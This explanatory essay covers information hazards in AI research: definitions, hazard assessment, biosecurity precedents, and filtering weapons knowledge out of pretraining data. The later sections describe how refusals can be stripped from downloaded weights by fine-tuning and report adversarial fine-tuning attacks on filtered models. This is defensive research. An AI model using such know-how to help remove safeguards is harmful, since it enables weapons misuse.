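# Handling dangerous information in AI research: not learning it, changing the incentives, and restricting its spread

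## What makes AI research information dangerous, and the three responses

An information hazard is a risk of harm from the spread of true information. Most research carries little of this risk, and scientists publish by default so that others can check and build on their results. In artificial intelligence (AI) research, publishing sometimes has serious drawbacks. A paper on a better training method helps careful and reckless laboratories equally, and a study of whether a chatbot could help someone grow a pathogen may itself contain advice on growing it. Researchers can respond to such risks in three ways: leave the research undone, change what others stand to gain by using the result, or limit who learns of it.

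### What the term covers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of an information hazard in *Information Hazards* (2011). It is a risk that arises when true information spreads, or could spread, and "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He left out false information, which also does plenty of damage, because the ways it does so are mostly obvious. Because the definition covers information that could spread, even an unpublished result on one laptop poses a hazard, since someone may steal the laptop. Strictly, the hazard is the risk, and the recipe, code or finding behind it is hazardous information.

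In *What are information hazards?* (2020), the research group Convergence Analysis pointed out that a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology is an information hazard even if the technology later proves safe, because the term refers to the risk of harm. The group preferred the weaker label "potential information hazard" where nobody has a specific reason to expect harm. Without a limit of this kind, the term would become too broad and could apply to all of biology.

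The short form, "infohazard", causes more confusion because people use it in two senses, which Yudkowsky (2022) distinguishes in *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*. One is information that harms the person who hears it, such as a spoiler for a novel, which that person would rather not be told. The other is information like a cheap way to make a nuclear weapon out of household materials. Learning it would do the average person no direct harm, and they might even profit by using or selling the secret, but everyone else would be much worse off if it spread. Yudkowsky wanted a separate word for this second kind and eventually settled on "exfohazard", which some forum writers now use. Bostrom's definition covers both kinds, and his typology includes an entry for spoilers.

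A warning label is enough for a spoiler, because a reader who dreads it will help keep it away from herself. Nobody can count on that help when the person learning a secret would gain from it and strangers would be harmed. The dangerous results of AI research are overwhelmingly of this second kind, like the household bomb.

### How information passes from one person to another

Bostrom listed six modes of transfer, four of which matter most for AI research. A bakery with a famous loaf and a jealous rival across the street provides a harmless example of all four.

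Suppose a rival wants to copy a bakery's bread. If the rival gets the recipe, with its exact weights and oven temperatures, that is a data hazard. In an idea hazard, the rival hears only that the bakery never kneads its dough, but a competent baker can work out the rest. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough, as Bostrom remarked of the nuclear bomb. An attention hazard arises when someone points to information that is already public, as when a customer mentions the page of an old library cookbook where the recipe has sat for decades among thousands of others. In a template hazard, the rival is told nothing but watches how the bakery runs its night shift and copies the arrangement.

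AI research has examples of each. Training code is data. The discovery that a model answers better if it first works through a problem at length is an idea, and a company that sells such a model also reveals the idea. A laboratory's way of organising its experiments is a template. Attention is the easiest to overlook, but Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) treats as hazardous even the news that the company uses a published technique to train networks faster.

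Withholding the details of a finding may achieve little if the idea is most of the danger, and repeating a finding that is already on the internet is not necessarily harmless. However, Bostrom warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the attempt will infer that the secret is worth having.

### Algorithmic insights and misuse knowledge

Hazardous information in AI research comes in two main kinds. One makes AI systems better. The other helps a person do damage directly.

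*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the term "algorithmic insight" for new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. An insight may concern the training of a model, the adjustments that follow training and take less computing power, or the way the finished model runs. Some insights fit into a few sentences, while others are whole training systems of tens of thousands of lines of code.

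The danger here is indirect. An insight lets whoever holds it build a more capable system sooner with the same computers, or build the same system for less money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power a language model needs to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold efficiency gain each year. They say it is highly contested whether the wide spread of such gains is good or bad for society. Most users also want cheaper and better models.

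Secret techniques may matter less at the frontier than that figure suggests. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress there mainly to a nearly 5,000-fold growth in training compute (the computing power spent on training), with only modest contributions from shared or company-specific techniques. The two findings are compatible, because the first measures how cheaply developers can reach a given level of capability and the second measures what pushed the best models beyond it. Technical progress had its largest effects below the frontier, where it lowers the cost of existing capabilities for everybody, including people with bad intentions.

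The RAND report's own example calls for caution for the same reason. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched leading American models on several benchmarks with, by public accounts, about a tenth of the compute and budget, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit algorithmic innovation with at least part of this. But the company's reported 5.6 million dollars covered only the final training run, and analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over 500 million. Better algorithms helped DeepSeek do more with its computers, but it still needed a lot of them.

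Misuse knowledge is information that helps someone cause harm directly, for example with a pathogen or a cyberattack. AI researchers acquire it largely by testing for danger. One such test is the uplift study, which compares how well people perform a task with an AI system and with, for example, only the internet. If the task is a step in making a weapon, the study can itself produce misuse knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international review of the evidence on AI risks, adds that running or publishing such a study may inadvertently breach national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Researchers therefore often use proxy tasks, which are harmless procedures that resemble the dangerous one, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, but these provide weaker evidence about the actual danger.

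The two kinds overlap. Evaluators need ways to draw out abilities that a model does not readily show, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) flags methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities as possibly too sensitive to share. Such a method is know-how about AI models, but it also helps attackers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worry similarly about techniques applied after training, because small teams or even individuals can afford to use them on models that anyone can download.

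The distinction still matters because it affects how many people can act on the information. A training recipe is of little direct use to someone without the computers, data and engineers to carry it out, although that person could sell it to a company that has them. Some misuse knowledge requires much less equipment. An attack method that needs only a laptop has to be kept from far more people than a training insight that only a handful of rich competitors could use.

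### Why neither behaves like model weights

Much of the discussion of AI security concerns model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Weights are stored as a file, so a company can keep them on a few guarded servers, forbid copies on laptops and watch for large data transfers. A thief who gets the file anyway has a working model that same day without doing any research.

An insight can exist at once in code, documents, chat messages and the memories of the people who worked on it, which is why RAND drew up a separate set of security levels for insights. Even important insights can be compact enough to leak easily. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that an insight like the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*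 (2025), non-disclosure agreements and trade-secret law can hold back specific information, but researchers still take methods and tacit expertise with them when they change jobs.

A thief who steals an insight rather than a model's weights can also use it in later models, whereas newer models will overtake a stolen model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further. Someone who had obtained this technique before publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every large language model they trained from then on.

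Knowledge of how to misuse AI spreads as easily as an insight does, and someone who has it may not need to train a model. Nobody can delete it from people's memories, though they might be able to find and delete the copies of a file.

### Three points at which to act

Bostrom thought that the benefits of information often outweigh its costs by so much that the right response is to proceed as though no hazard existed. In other cases, people can avoid discovering the information, change the incentives to use it, or restrict its spread.

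A hypothetical case shows how the three responses differ. A researcher at an AI company suspects that a model learns faster when its training text is in a particular order. If she is right, a training run that now costs $90 million in computing will cost $30 million. Her employer could train a much larger model for the old price, and a competitor with a third of the budget could build a model that only the richest companies can afford today.

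At the start she has only a hunch, and the company can decide not to test it. Then there is no result for anyone to leak, steal or sell. Bostrom noted that investing less in certain discoveries is milder than suppressing them afterwards. But the company goes on paying 90 million, and a competitor may have the same hunch next month and test it. Some proposals would therefore bind everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would restrict certain research on AI algorithms and hardware and forbid its parties to fund, host, teach or publish the prohibited work.

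Suppose instead that she ran the experiment, it worked, and several companies now know. They can't unlearn the result, but their incentives can still affect how they use it. A company that expects to lose everything by coming second will immediately put the 60 million it saves into a larger model and cut its safety tests short. A company with less to lose from second place might keep the money. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* models this choice mathematically, with developers who trade safety against speed and risk a disaster that would hurt them all. In that model, races in which a small lead greatly increases the chance of winning are at least as dangerous as other races under most assumptions. Telling developers how capable their rivals are has two opposing effects, so openness between competitors doesn't reliably make a race safer.

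Influencing how people use dangerous information makes most sense when the information is already public. *Information hazards* (2020), a follow-up post by Convergence Analysis, gives the example of nuclear weapons: everyone knows they are possible, so norms against building them and controls on nuclear material now do more good than secrecy about that fact. However, while incentives may influence a company that wants to win a market, they will do little to deter someone who wants to hurt people.

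The last possibility is that the technique works and only her team knows. The company can keep it secret by telling only six people the ordering, giving the other engineers text that is already sorted, and publishing no paper. Competitors go on paying 90 million until one of them finds the technique independently. The company's advantage lasts at most for this interval, called the rediscovery time, and ends sooner if somebody talks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. Secrecy also makes safety problems harder to catch inside the company, because an engineer who would have noticed that the new ordering makes the model less safe may not be among the six. Governments can also act at this point. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a rule under which high-risk organisations would submit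 their results to an outside authority before publication.

One difficulty with all three responses is that someone has to know the information to manage it. The reviewer who decides whether the ordering technique is too dangerous to share must first learn it, and is then one more person who could pass it on.

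## Judging whether a finding is hazardous

Choosing how to respond to a finding requires judging how dangerous it is. Nobody can do this carefully for everything they learn, so Convergence Analysis proposed a quick test for picking out the findings that need real thought. The test uses two criteria. Potency is how many people the information could affect, how badly and for how long. Counterfactual rarity is how few people already have the information or would soon get it anyway. What a researcher ate for breakfast may be rare knowledge but has no potency, while the fact that nuclear weapons are possible is extremely potent but widely known. A new way to engineer a virus is both potent and rare, so its discoverer should stop and think before going further.

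Passing this test doesn't make a finding harmful, since a cure for cancer would pass it too. The assessor still has to work out who might misuse the information, how soon they would get it anyway, whether a lack of information is what's stopping them, and whether defenders would gain more from it than attackers.

### How much harm, and by whom

How dangerous a fact is depends on who might get hold of it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2019) points out that even perfect knowledge of nuclear weapons is useful only to something like a state, whereas one person can exploit a flaw in a bank's software. Biological information falls between these extremes because using it takes some mixture of money, time, equipment and practised skill.

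Misusers also differ in what they could discover themselves. If the only plausible misusers are a few sophisticated states, publishing an easy discovery does little harm because they probably have it already, and honest researchers can use it. If the plausible misusers are a large number of amateurs, most of them may never have made the same discovery without help. Publication most helps people who can apply a piece of knowledge but could not have discovered it, a group that *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes as being in a "Goldilocks zone".

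Each part of an AI release helps a different group, which an assessor will miss by asking only whether "the paper" is dangerous. A strong scientific insight helps expert teams that had nearly reached it themselves. Code helps weaker teams, because strong ones could have written their own from the paper. Model weights help people who can't afford to train a model.

The hazard also depends on the size of the possible harm. In 2001 Australian researchers who wanted to control mouse populations altered the mousepox virus and found that the new version killed mice vaccinated against the old one. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so the same alteration might have helped smallpox escape its vaccine. Lewis and colleagues compare this with the discovery, reported in 2013, of an apparently new type of botulinum toxin. Past weapons programmes had trouble distributing even very lethal toxins, so at worst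 the toxin would have become a new weapon of terror, while the worst case for mousepox was a threat to civilisation. Lewis and colleagues would therefore demand a better reason for publishing the mousepox finding.

Organisations often combine severity and likelihood in a scoring grid. Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) drew up one for a RAND research centre in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*. Researchers score the likelihood and severity of the harm from one to five, and the grid converts the two scores into a risk level. As its designers warn, the grid works worst for rare disasters, because a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance can get the same score. For a hypothetical disaster that would kill ten million people, the smaller chance amounts to 1,000 expected deaths and the larger to 100,000. The designers suggest calculating the expected harm directly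 in such cases. That is sensible, but it will not help much if the assessor can't tell a 0.01% chance from a 1% chance.

### How long secrecy would last

Even information that will certainly come out may be worth keeping quiet for now. In *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, Bakerlee and Alexanian give an example that they admit is contrived. Suppose a design for a new biological weapon accounts for 5% of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years. If nobody discloses it, other people will rediscover it and discuss it widely in exactly ten years, so the world will face the danger for 20 of the 30 years. If someone discloses it today, the world will face the danger for all 30 years, which is 50% longer.

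If the risk grows in proportion to the time, and we count the total risk from all sources as 100, the design's contribution goes from 5 to 7.5 and the total rises to 102.5, an increase of 2.5%. Bakerlee and Alexanian call this an extra 2.5 "percentage points" of 30-year risk, which is correct only if the total counts as 100. If the chance of a catastrophe over the 30 years is instead 10%, another invented number, the design contributes half a percentage point and early disclosure adds a quarter of a point. The new total is then 10.25%, not the 12.5% we would get by adding 2.5 percentage points.

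A quarter of a point is still an alarming amount of harm for one careless blog post, but the example leaves out what defenders might do with ten years' extra warning. On the same assumptions, disclosure adds no net risk if the warning cuts the design's average yearly danger by a third, because 30 years at two-thirds of the danger carry the same total risk as 20 years at full danger. A cut of that size is easy for some threats, but nobody knows how to achieve it for others.

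In real cases the rediscovery date is itself a guess, and it depends on how many others are looking. Take the company from the earlier example, which found a cheaper way to order its training text. Suppose that five rivals are working on similar problems and that each has a 20% chance per year of finding the technique, independently of the others. These inputs are invented too. The chance that all five miss it in a given year is

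0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

which leaves a 67% chance that at least one of them finds it.

If the discovery can come at any moment, secrecy delays it by only about 11 months on average. Dividing 1 by 0.67 gives about 18 months, which is too long because that calculation counts in whole years and treats a discovery made in March as if it came in December. A single rival with the same individual odds would take about four and a half years on average.

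The answer also depends heavily on the 20% figure. If each rival had a 5% yearly chance, it would take almost four years on average for one of the five to succeed, and probably no one can estimate such chances to within a factor of four. Rivals also aren't fully independent. They read the same papers and hire from the same universities, so they tend to find or overlook the same things, which makes the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year lower than 67%. Some ideas take a long time to be rediscovered. Darwin worked out natural selection about 20 years before Wallace did, as Bakerlee and Alexanian note, and when Thomas Henry Huxley heard of it, he exclaimed how stupid he had been not to think of it. A rival who finds the technique may also keep it secret, in which case the company has lost its lead but the public still doesn't know about the technique.

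Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers deciding whether to publish should consider the chance that attackers will discover the information themselves, but not the chance that another researcher will publish it. Researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore reject the common excuse that someone else will publish soon anyway. If five laboratories all publish because they expect the others to, their expectation comes true only because they acted on it.

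This conflicts with the rarity test, which counts anyone who is likely to share the information soon. Shevlane and Dafoe's argument is stronger where researchers can agree on a norm and mostly keep to it. Where they can't, perhaps because a single optimist can publish even if everyone else holds back (the unilateralist's curse), a researcher who stays silent should recognize that this may delay the information's spread only briefly.

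### Whether information is what misusers lack

Withholding information protects people only if a would-be misuser needs it. Lewis and colleagues compare a dangerous project to a puzzle. A piece is less hazardous when many others are still missing, and the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous because it saves the misuser the most work. That piece may be skill at a technique rather than an experimental result. Information can also replace other resources. For example, a method that works with cheap equipment is most valuable to someone with little money.

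In biology, many people think the hardest part is tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from practice, such as keeping a culture free of contamination or recognising unhealthy cells. If they are right, a beginner will still get stuck in the lab even when a chatbot explains every step. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this with a randomised trial in the summer of 2025 (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026).

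The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. All of them could use the internet. Seventy-seven could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers, while the other 76 could not use AI models. The staff set goals and taught safety, but provided no protocols and didn't say which materials to use. The tasks modelled reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The core sequence had three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus.

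Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Nearly everyone failed, including people who had full internet access for two months, which is some evidence that lack of access to published information was not the main obstacle.

The study by Hong and colleagues is weak evidence about what AI adds. There were only nine successes, and the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with the models cutting success by three-quarters or more than doubling it. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

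The partial results slightly favour the group with AI. In cell culture, 69% of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A later analysis of all the tasks together, not planned in advance, estimated a benefit of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, as one would expect if they needed to watch someone do the work.

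Poor hands-on skill was only part of the problem, though. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. The DNA task began with a purely computational step, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a set. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, Hong and colleagues had counted 56 as requesting the right pieces, but many of those 56 had also requested wrong ones. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used wrong pieces in their last attempt (including the four whom Hong and colleagues had already counted as wrong), and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did, so the success rate at the bench was 41% rather than the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the earlier count.

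The 29 may have been the abler participants, so 41% is probably too high. Still, the models had often given incorrect advice, and correct information was part of what many participants lacked. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. The trial is therefore a poor guide to how much current models can help a novice, and Hong and colleagues themselves warn against using it to estimate the worst case. But the trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project.

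Information matters more for work done on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a study in which novices with AI help were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based biology tasks than novices with the internet alone. The review adds that people with some university biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask precise questions and evaluate the answers. An assessor who considers only complete beginners may therefore be focusing on the wrong group of potential misusers.

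### Whether defenders gain more

A finding that helps attackers may help defenders even more. The standard example is a software flaw. Once the maker hears of it, programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and computers install it automatically. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway. Publishing a flaw therefore usually makes software safer, at least if the maker has had time to prepare a patch first.

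Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers have borrowed the conclusion that disclosure helps defenders without checking that the same conditions hold. Disclosure helps a defender only if she didn't already have the information, an effective remedy exists, and people can realistically adopt it. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from any one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which had to be done building by building. Disclosure helps defenders even less in nuclear engineering, because a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone build stronger bunkers.

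They expect much AI misuse to resemble the master key more than the software flaw, since it often exploits the way people deal with one another. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's trust in a familiar voice, which no software patch can fix. Software that detects fakes is only a partial defence. The team behind Grover, a model built to generate fake news for research, found that once a detector had filtered out the obvious fakes, the remaining articles were harder to catch. Moreover, the defenders are often large technology companies with many AI researchers, so they are the most likely to have made the discovery already.

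Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases. They reasoned about the field rather than measuring outcomes, and they considered no benefits of publication other than security. Their reasoning also suggests exceptions, such as AI techniques that find flaws in software, since those flaws can still be patched.

A warning can help attackers too. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri of al-Qaeda wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

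Secrecy can also do harm. The discoverers of one botulinum toxin reported that existing antitoxins didn't neutralise it, and they withheld its genetic sequence because no antitoxin was available. They meant well, but this also kept out most of the groups that might have developed one. When other laboratories eventually received the bacteria, their tests contradicted the original findings about the sequence and the antitoxins. Lewis and colleagues generally treat uncertainty as a reason for caution, since underestimating a hazard usually does more harm than overestimating it. But they also value information that clarifies how big a hazard is, and in this case caution delayed that information.

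Disclosing a finding can reduce one danger while adding to another. In 2011 a Dutch virologist announced that his laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu contagious among mammals, and a second team reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment. Publishing the mutations would make it easier to build a dangerous strain, but it would also let health agencies check wild birds for those mutations, in case the virus was evolving that way naturally. People who mainly fear terrorism and people who mainly fear a natural pandemic weigh these effects differently, and the two groups have largely failed to convince each other.

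### Where the judgement goes wrong

People see the dangers of their own field best, and they carry its habits into other fields. The man who published the master-key method came from computer security, where disclosure is normal, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Likewise, an AI researcher who finds a new way to draw out a model's abilities will easily imagine a competitor copying it, but may not know what a virologist could do with it. Researchers who fill in the RAND form assess how well anyone could prevent, detect or trace misuse of their results. Atanda and colleagues concede that this may be beyond the researchers' expertise, and accept "I don't know" as an answer. Researchers can ask someone from the other field, but that reveals the finding to one more person.

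Another mistake is to judge each paper alone. When OpenAI held back part of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, some critics objected that the model's text was too hard to control to be useful for disinformation. Other researchers soon began to solve that problem. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore recommend judging the whole family of methods that a paper is likely to lead to, including what others could do by combining it with their own work. Taken too far, this approach would treat most research as hazardous, because nearly any finding could contribute to something dangerous. Lewis and colleagues offer a useful limit by counting a finding as high-risk only if it adds significantly to the harm people could already do with widely available information.

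A finding can become more hazardous as tools improve. The genome of the smallpox virus is freely available online, and nobody can now withdraw it. It is of little use to someone who can't make the virus from it, but it becomes more hazardous as DNA synthesis gets cheaper. Revill and Jefferson argue that information and communications technology has already weakened the barrier that tacit knowledge once provided. An assessor should therefore consider the tools people will have in a few years as well as the ones they have today. Anyone who decided in mid-2025 that a protocol was safe to publish because a novice with a chatbot couldn't follow it was relying partly on errors that newer models no longer make.

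## Not learning it: research left undone and knowledge kept out of models

The main advantage of deliberately not learning dangerous information is that there is nothing to steal. The drawback is that people who would have used the information well don't have it either. Researchers can take this approach by choosing not to study some questions. Developers have also begun to apply it to AI models, either by keeping certain documents out of the training text or by training a model so that they can remove the knowledge afterwards.

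### Leaving questions alone

Researchers can turn down a project before it starts or stop once it looks more dangerous than they expected. Turning it down is safer, because a project that stops halfway leaves behind notebooks, code and people who can guess the result. If the company with the idea about ordering its training text runs one small experiment and stops after a promising result, its staff already know most of what a rival would want to know. A team that wants to be able to stop should therefore decide beforehand which early result would end the project.

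Ideas for doing harm also come up in conversation, often among people trying to prevent it. Bakerlee and Alexanian wrote their guidance for such discussions, and the version quoted here is for students on a biosecurity course from the training organisation BlueDot Impact. Its central rule is not to brainstorm new ways of causing harm with biology. Bakerlee and Alexanian worry that, because few other people think about the largest-scale biological threats, well-meaning discussion groups could produce most of the dangerous ideas.

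Under the guidance, students can instead discuss historical threats, such as smallpox, the 1918 influenza and the Soviet weapons programme. If they need something worse, they can imagine a respiratory virus that kills 99% of the people it infects, spreads as easily as measles and resists every current vaccine, as long as nobody speculates about how its biology would work. A group can plan mask stockpiles for this virus without learning anything that would help someone build it.

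Students should also concentrate on defences that work against many threats at once, such as cleaner indoor air, protective equipment and vaccines that manufacturers can adapt quickly. The best argument for the whole approach is that if the right response to a newly imagined pathogen is an air filter that people already planned to install, imagining the pathogen has only added danger. The argument is weaker where a defence depends on the details of the threat. Programmers have to look for software flaws in order to patch them, for example, and Bakerlee and Alexanian accept that telling a few people who could develop a countermeasure is sometimes right.

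Students should consult someone more experienced before acting on a worrying idea, for example by publishing a blog post about it. This is because of the unilateralist's curse, in which one optimist can spread an idea even if everyone else stays silent.

Under the guidance, anyone may interrupt a conversation that turns to a dangerous idea, and a group should agree on this at the start. But an open warning can draw attention to the idea, so it can be better to change the subject quietly and talk to the speaker afterwards.

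One item on the guidance's list of safe topics shows how hard these rules are to follow in AI research. Students may discuss how well chatbots explain classic biological weapons such as anthrax, including the published methods for measuring this, but discussing how well chatbots come up with ideas for new weapons could be hazardous. Yet as models improve, a company needs to know how well a model can do this before releasing it. Evaluators can learn part of the answer from proxy tasks, but they can't do their jobs if they strictly follow the rule against brainstorming.

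### Two fields that held back

Abstention by one laboratory achieves little if the next one carries on. Biologists have twice tried to get a whole field to hold back.

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and he put the experiment off. By 1974 joining DNA from different species had become much easier. That July, Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment, and as far as anyone knows, laboratories complied. The first kind gave bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the second joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

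The following February about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They replaced the pause with precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments, and left a few experiments off limits. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into rules for the researchers it funded.

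Several things made this pause easy to keep. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and the scientists whose work would be delayed had proposed the pause themselves. It covered a short list of experiments and lasted about seven months, ending with a meeting where scientists could expect to get permission to resume. The biotechnology industry barely existed, so few companies stood to lose money. The danger was also mainly from accidents, and a careless experimenter might well be the first to fall ill.

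The second case dates from December 2024, when 38 scientists called on their colleagues in *Science* not to create mirror bacteria. Many of life's molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things use only one of the two. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. In the worst case it would spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The scientists asked funders not to support such work unless compelling evidence emerged that it was safe.

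Some of the signatories had been working towards mirror cells and were giving up their own plans, but they weren't giving up much else. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would take a large investment. Chemists can still make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs, without a mirror bacterium. This restraint has not yet been seriously tested, because nobody has been able to make a mirror bacterium.

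Work on AI algorithms meets few of these conditions. Many companies and universities can run the experiments, often on rented computers, and outsiders cannot tell what those computers are running. The results may be worth tens of millions of dollars on the next training run. Companies can also rarely promise their staff that the pause will end in seven months. Abstention is more likely to work for a project that is distant, expensive and of little use to honest people, such as an AI model designed only to invent nerve agents, than for a cheaper way to train chatbots.

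### What nobody finds out

A company that leaves dangerous research undone has no secret to guard, but as with secrecy, the protection lasts at most until someone else makes the discovery. The company also can't use that time to prepare defenses, as it could if it had found the answer and kept it secret. If the discoverer is hostile, defenders will start from nothing on the day of the attack.

A less obvious drawback of leaving research undone is that nobody learns how serious the danger is. After Asilomar, biologists continued the disputed research under strict precautions, and by the end of the 1970s their experiments suggested that most of the risks were much smaller than they had feared. The National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules, and in 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by bacteria carrying a human gene. If the 1974 letter had called for a permanent ban, people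 would probably still think it had prevented a disaster, because nobody would have done the experiments that suggested otherwise.

Closer study of mirror bacteria, by contrast, turned researchers away from making them. Researchers had seen mirror cells as an interesting goal for years, and it took an analysis of almost 300 pages to persuade many of them that they should give it up. That analysis was possible because researchers could study how an immune system would respond to mirror molecules without working out how to build a mirror bacterium.

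Leaving research undone is therefore easier to justify when people can judge the consequences of a discovery before making it. For example, a company can work out what its rivals would do if training runs cost a third as much, even if it doesn't yet know how to achieve that saving. This is much harder with a software flaw, because nobody can tell how bad the flaw is until someone has found it.

### Filtering what a model reads

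A language model learns most of its facts in pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, when it learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. If that collection includes papers on engineering viruses, the finished model will be able to answer questions about the subject. Developers usually deal with this after pretraining, by training the model to refuse dangerous requests or by running a second program that blocks them. But the knowledge is still in the model's weights, and anyone who has downloaded them can remove the refusals with a little more training. Developers can also try to make a finished model "unlearn" a subject, but this too tends to be quick to reverse.

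The alternative is to remove dangerous documents before training begins. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage filter for biology. The researchers used a language model to compile a list of telltale terms from 24,453 documents on biological research with possible weapons uses. A simple program then searched every training document for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, about 92%, went straight into the training set. A classifier, a small model trained to sort text into categories, could then score the rest and remove those it rated as dangerous. This filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. For the main phase of training, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more terms.

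They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights) from scratch, some on the filtered text and some on all of it. Each model read 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. On the standard quiz on hazardous biology, always choosing the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46%, when random guessing should give 25%. On a version without this weakness, in which the models had to rate each answer separately, the models trained on filtered text did no better than chance. Their scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense showed no apparent loss.

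O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. The models withstood 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology. Earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had failed within several hundred steps.

As O'Brien and colleagues admit, 10,000 training steps is not many in absolute terms. Their attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone who can run it for that long can run it for longer. They think the real obstacle is finding good training material. The harmless stand-in dataset they used was part of a collection of datasets and quizzes that cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a truly dangerous dataset would probably be harder to assemble. This difficulty helps against an amateur, but a state weapons programme already employs the people who could write the dataset.

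Anthropic tried filtering too, with a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the model's score on a quiz about them fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model's margin above chance fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Tests of prose, code and general knowledge showed no significant loss, while the mathematics results were too noisy to support much of a conclusion.

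The classifier that did best in advance tests used a large, expensive model. But when Chen and colleagues added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the weapons quiz than one trained without any filter. The documents used in the advance tests had come from an AI model and apparently differed from real web pages.

Removing whole documents also discards harmless text, since a long article on public health may contain only two hazardous sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. This reduced medical ability as much as removing documents did, with less damage to other abilities. Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Their largest filtered models were about as good at medical text as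 ordinary models trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

Filtering training data appears to keep facts out of a model but not to prevent unwanted behaviour. When other researchers removed rude and hateful text from the data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into producing such text than ordinary models. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because exact knowledge, such as the conditions under which a virus grows, comes from a few documents, whereas a model can learn to be offensive from almost anything.

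### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Because filters mislabel some text, they either discard a lot of harmless text or let dangerous text through, depending on how strict they are. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that a filter from the *Deep Ignorance* project caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but more than half of what it removed was harmless. The paper also tests a method that copes better with labeling mistakes, in which the model reads everything but stores the dangerous knowledge in a part that developers can later delete.

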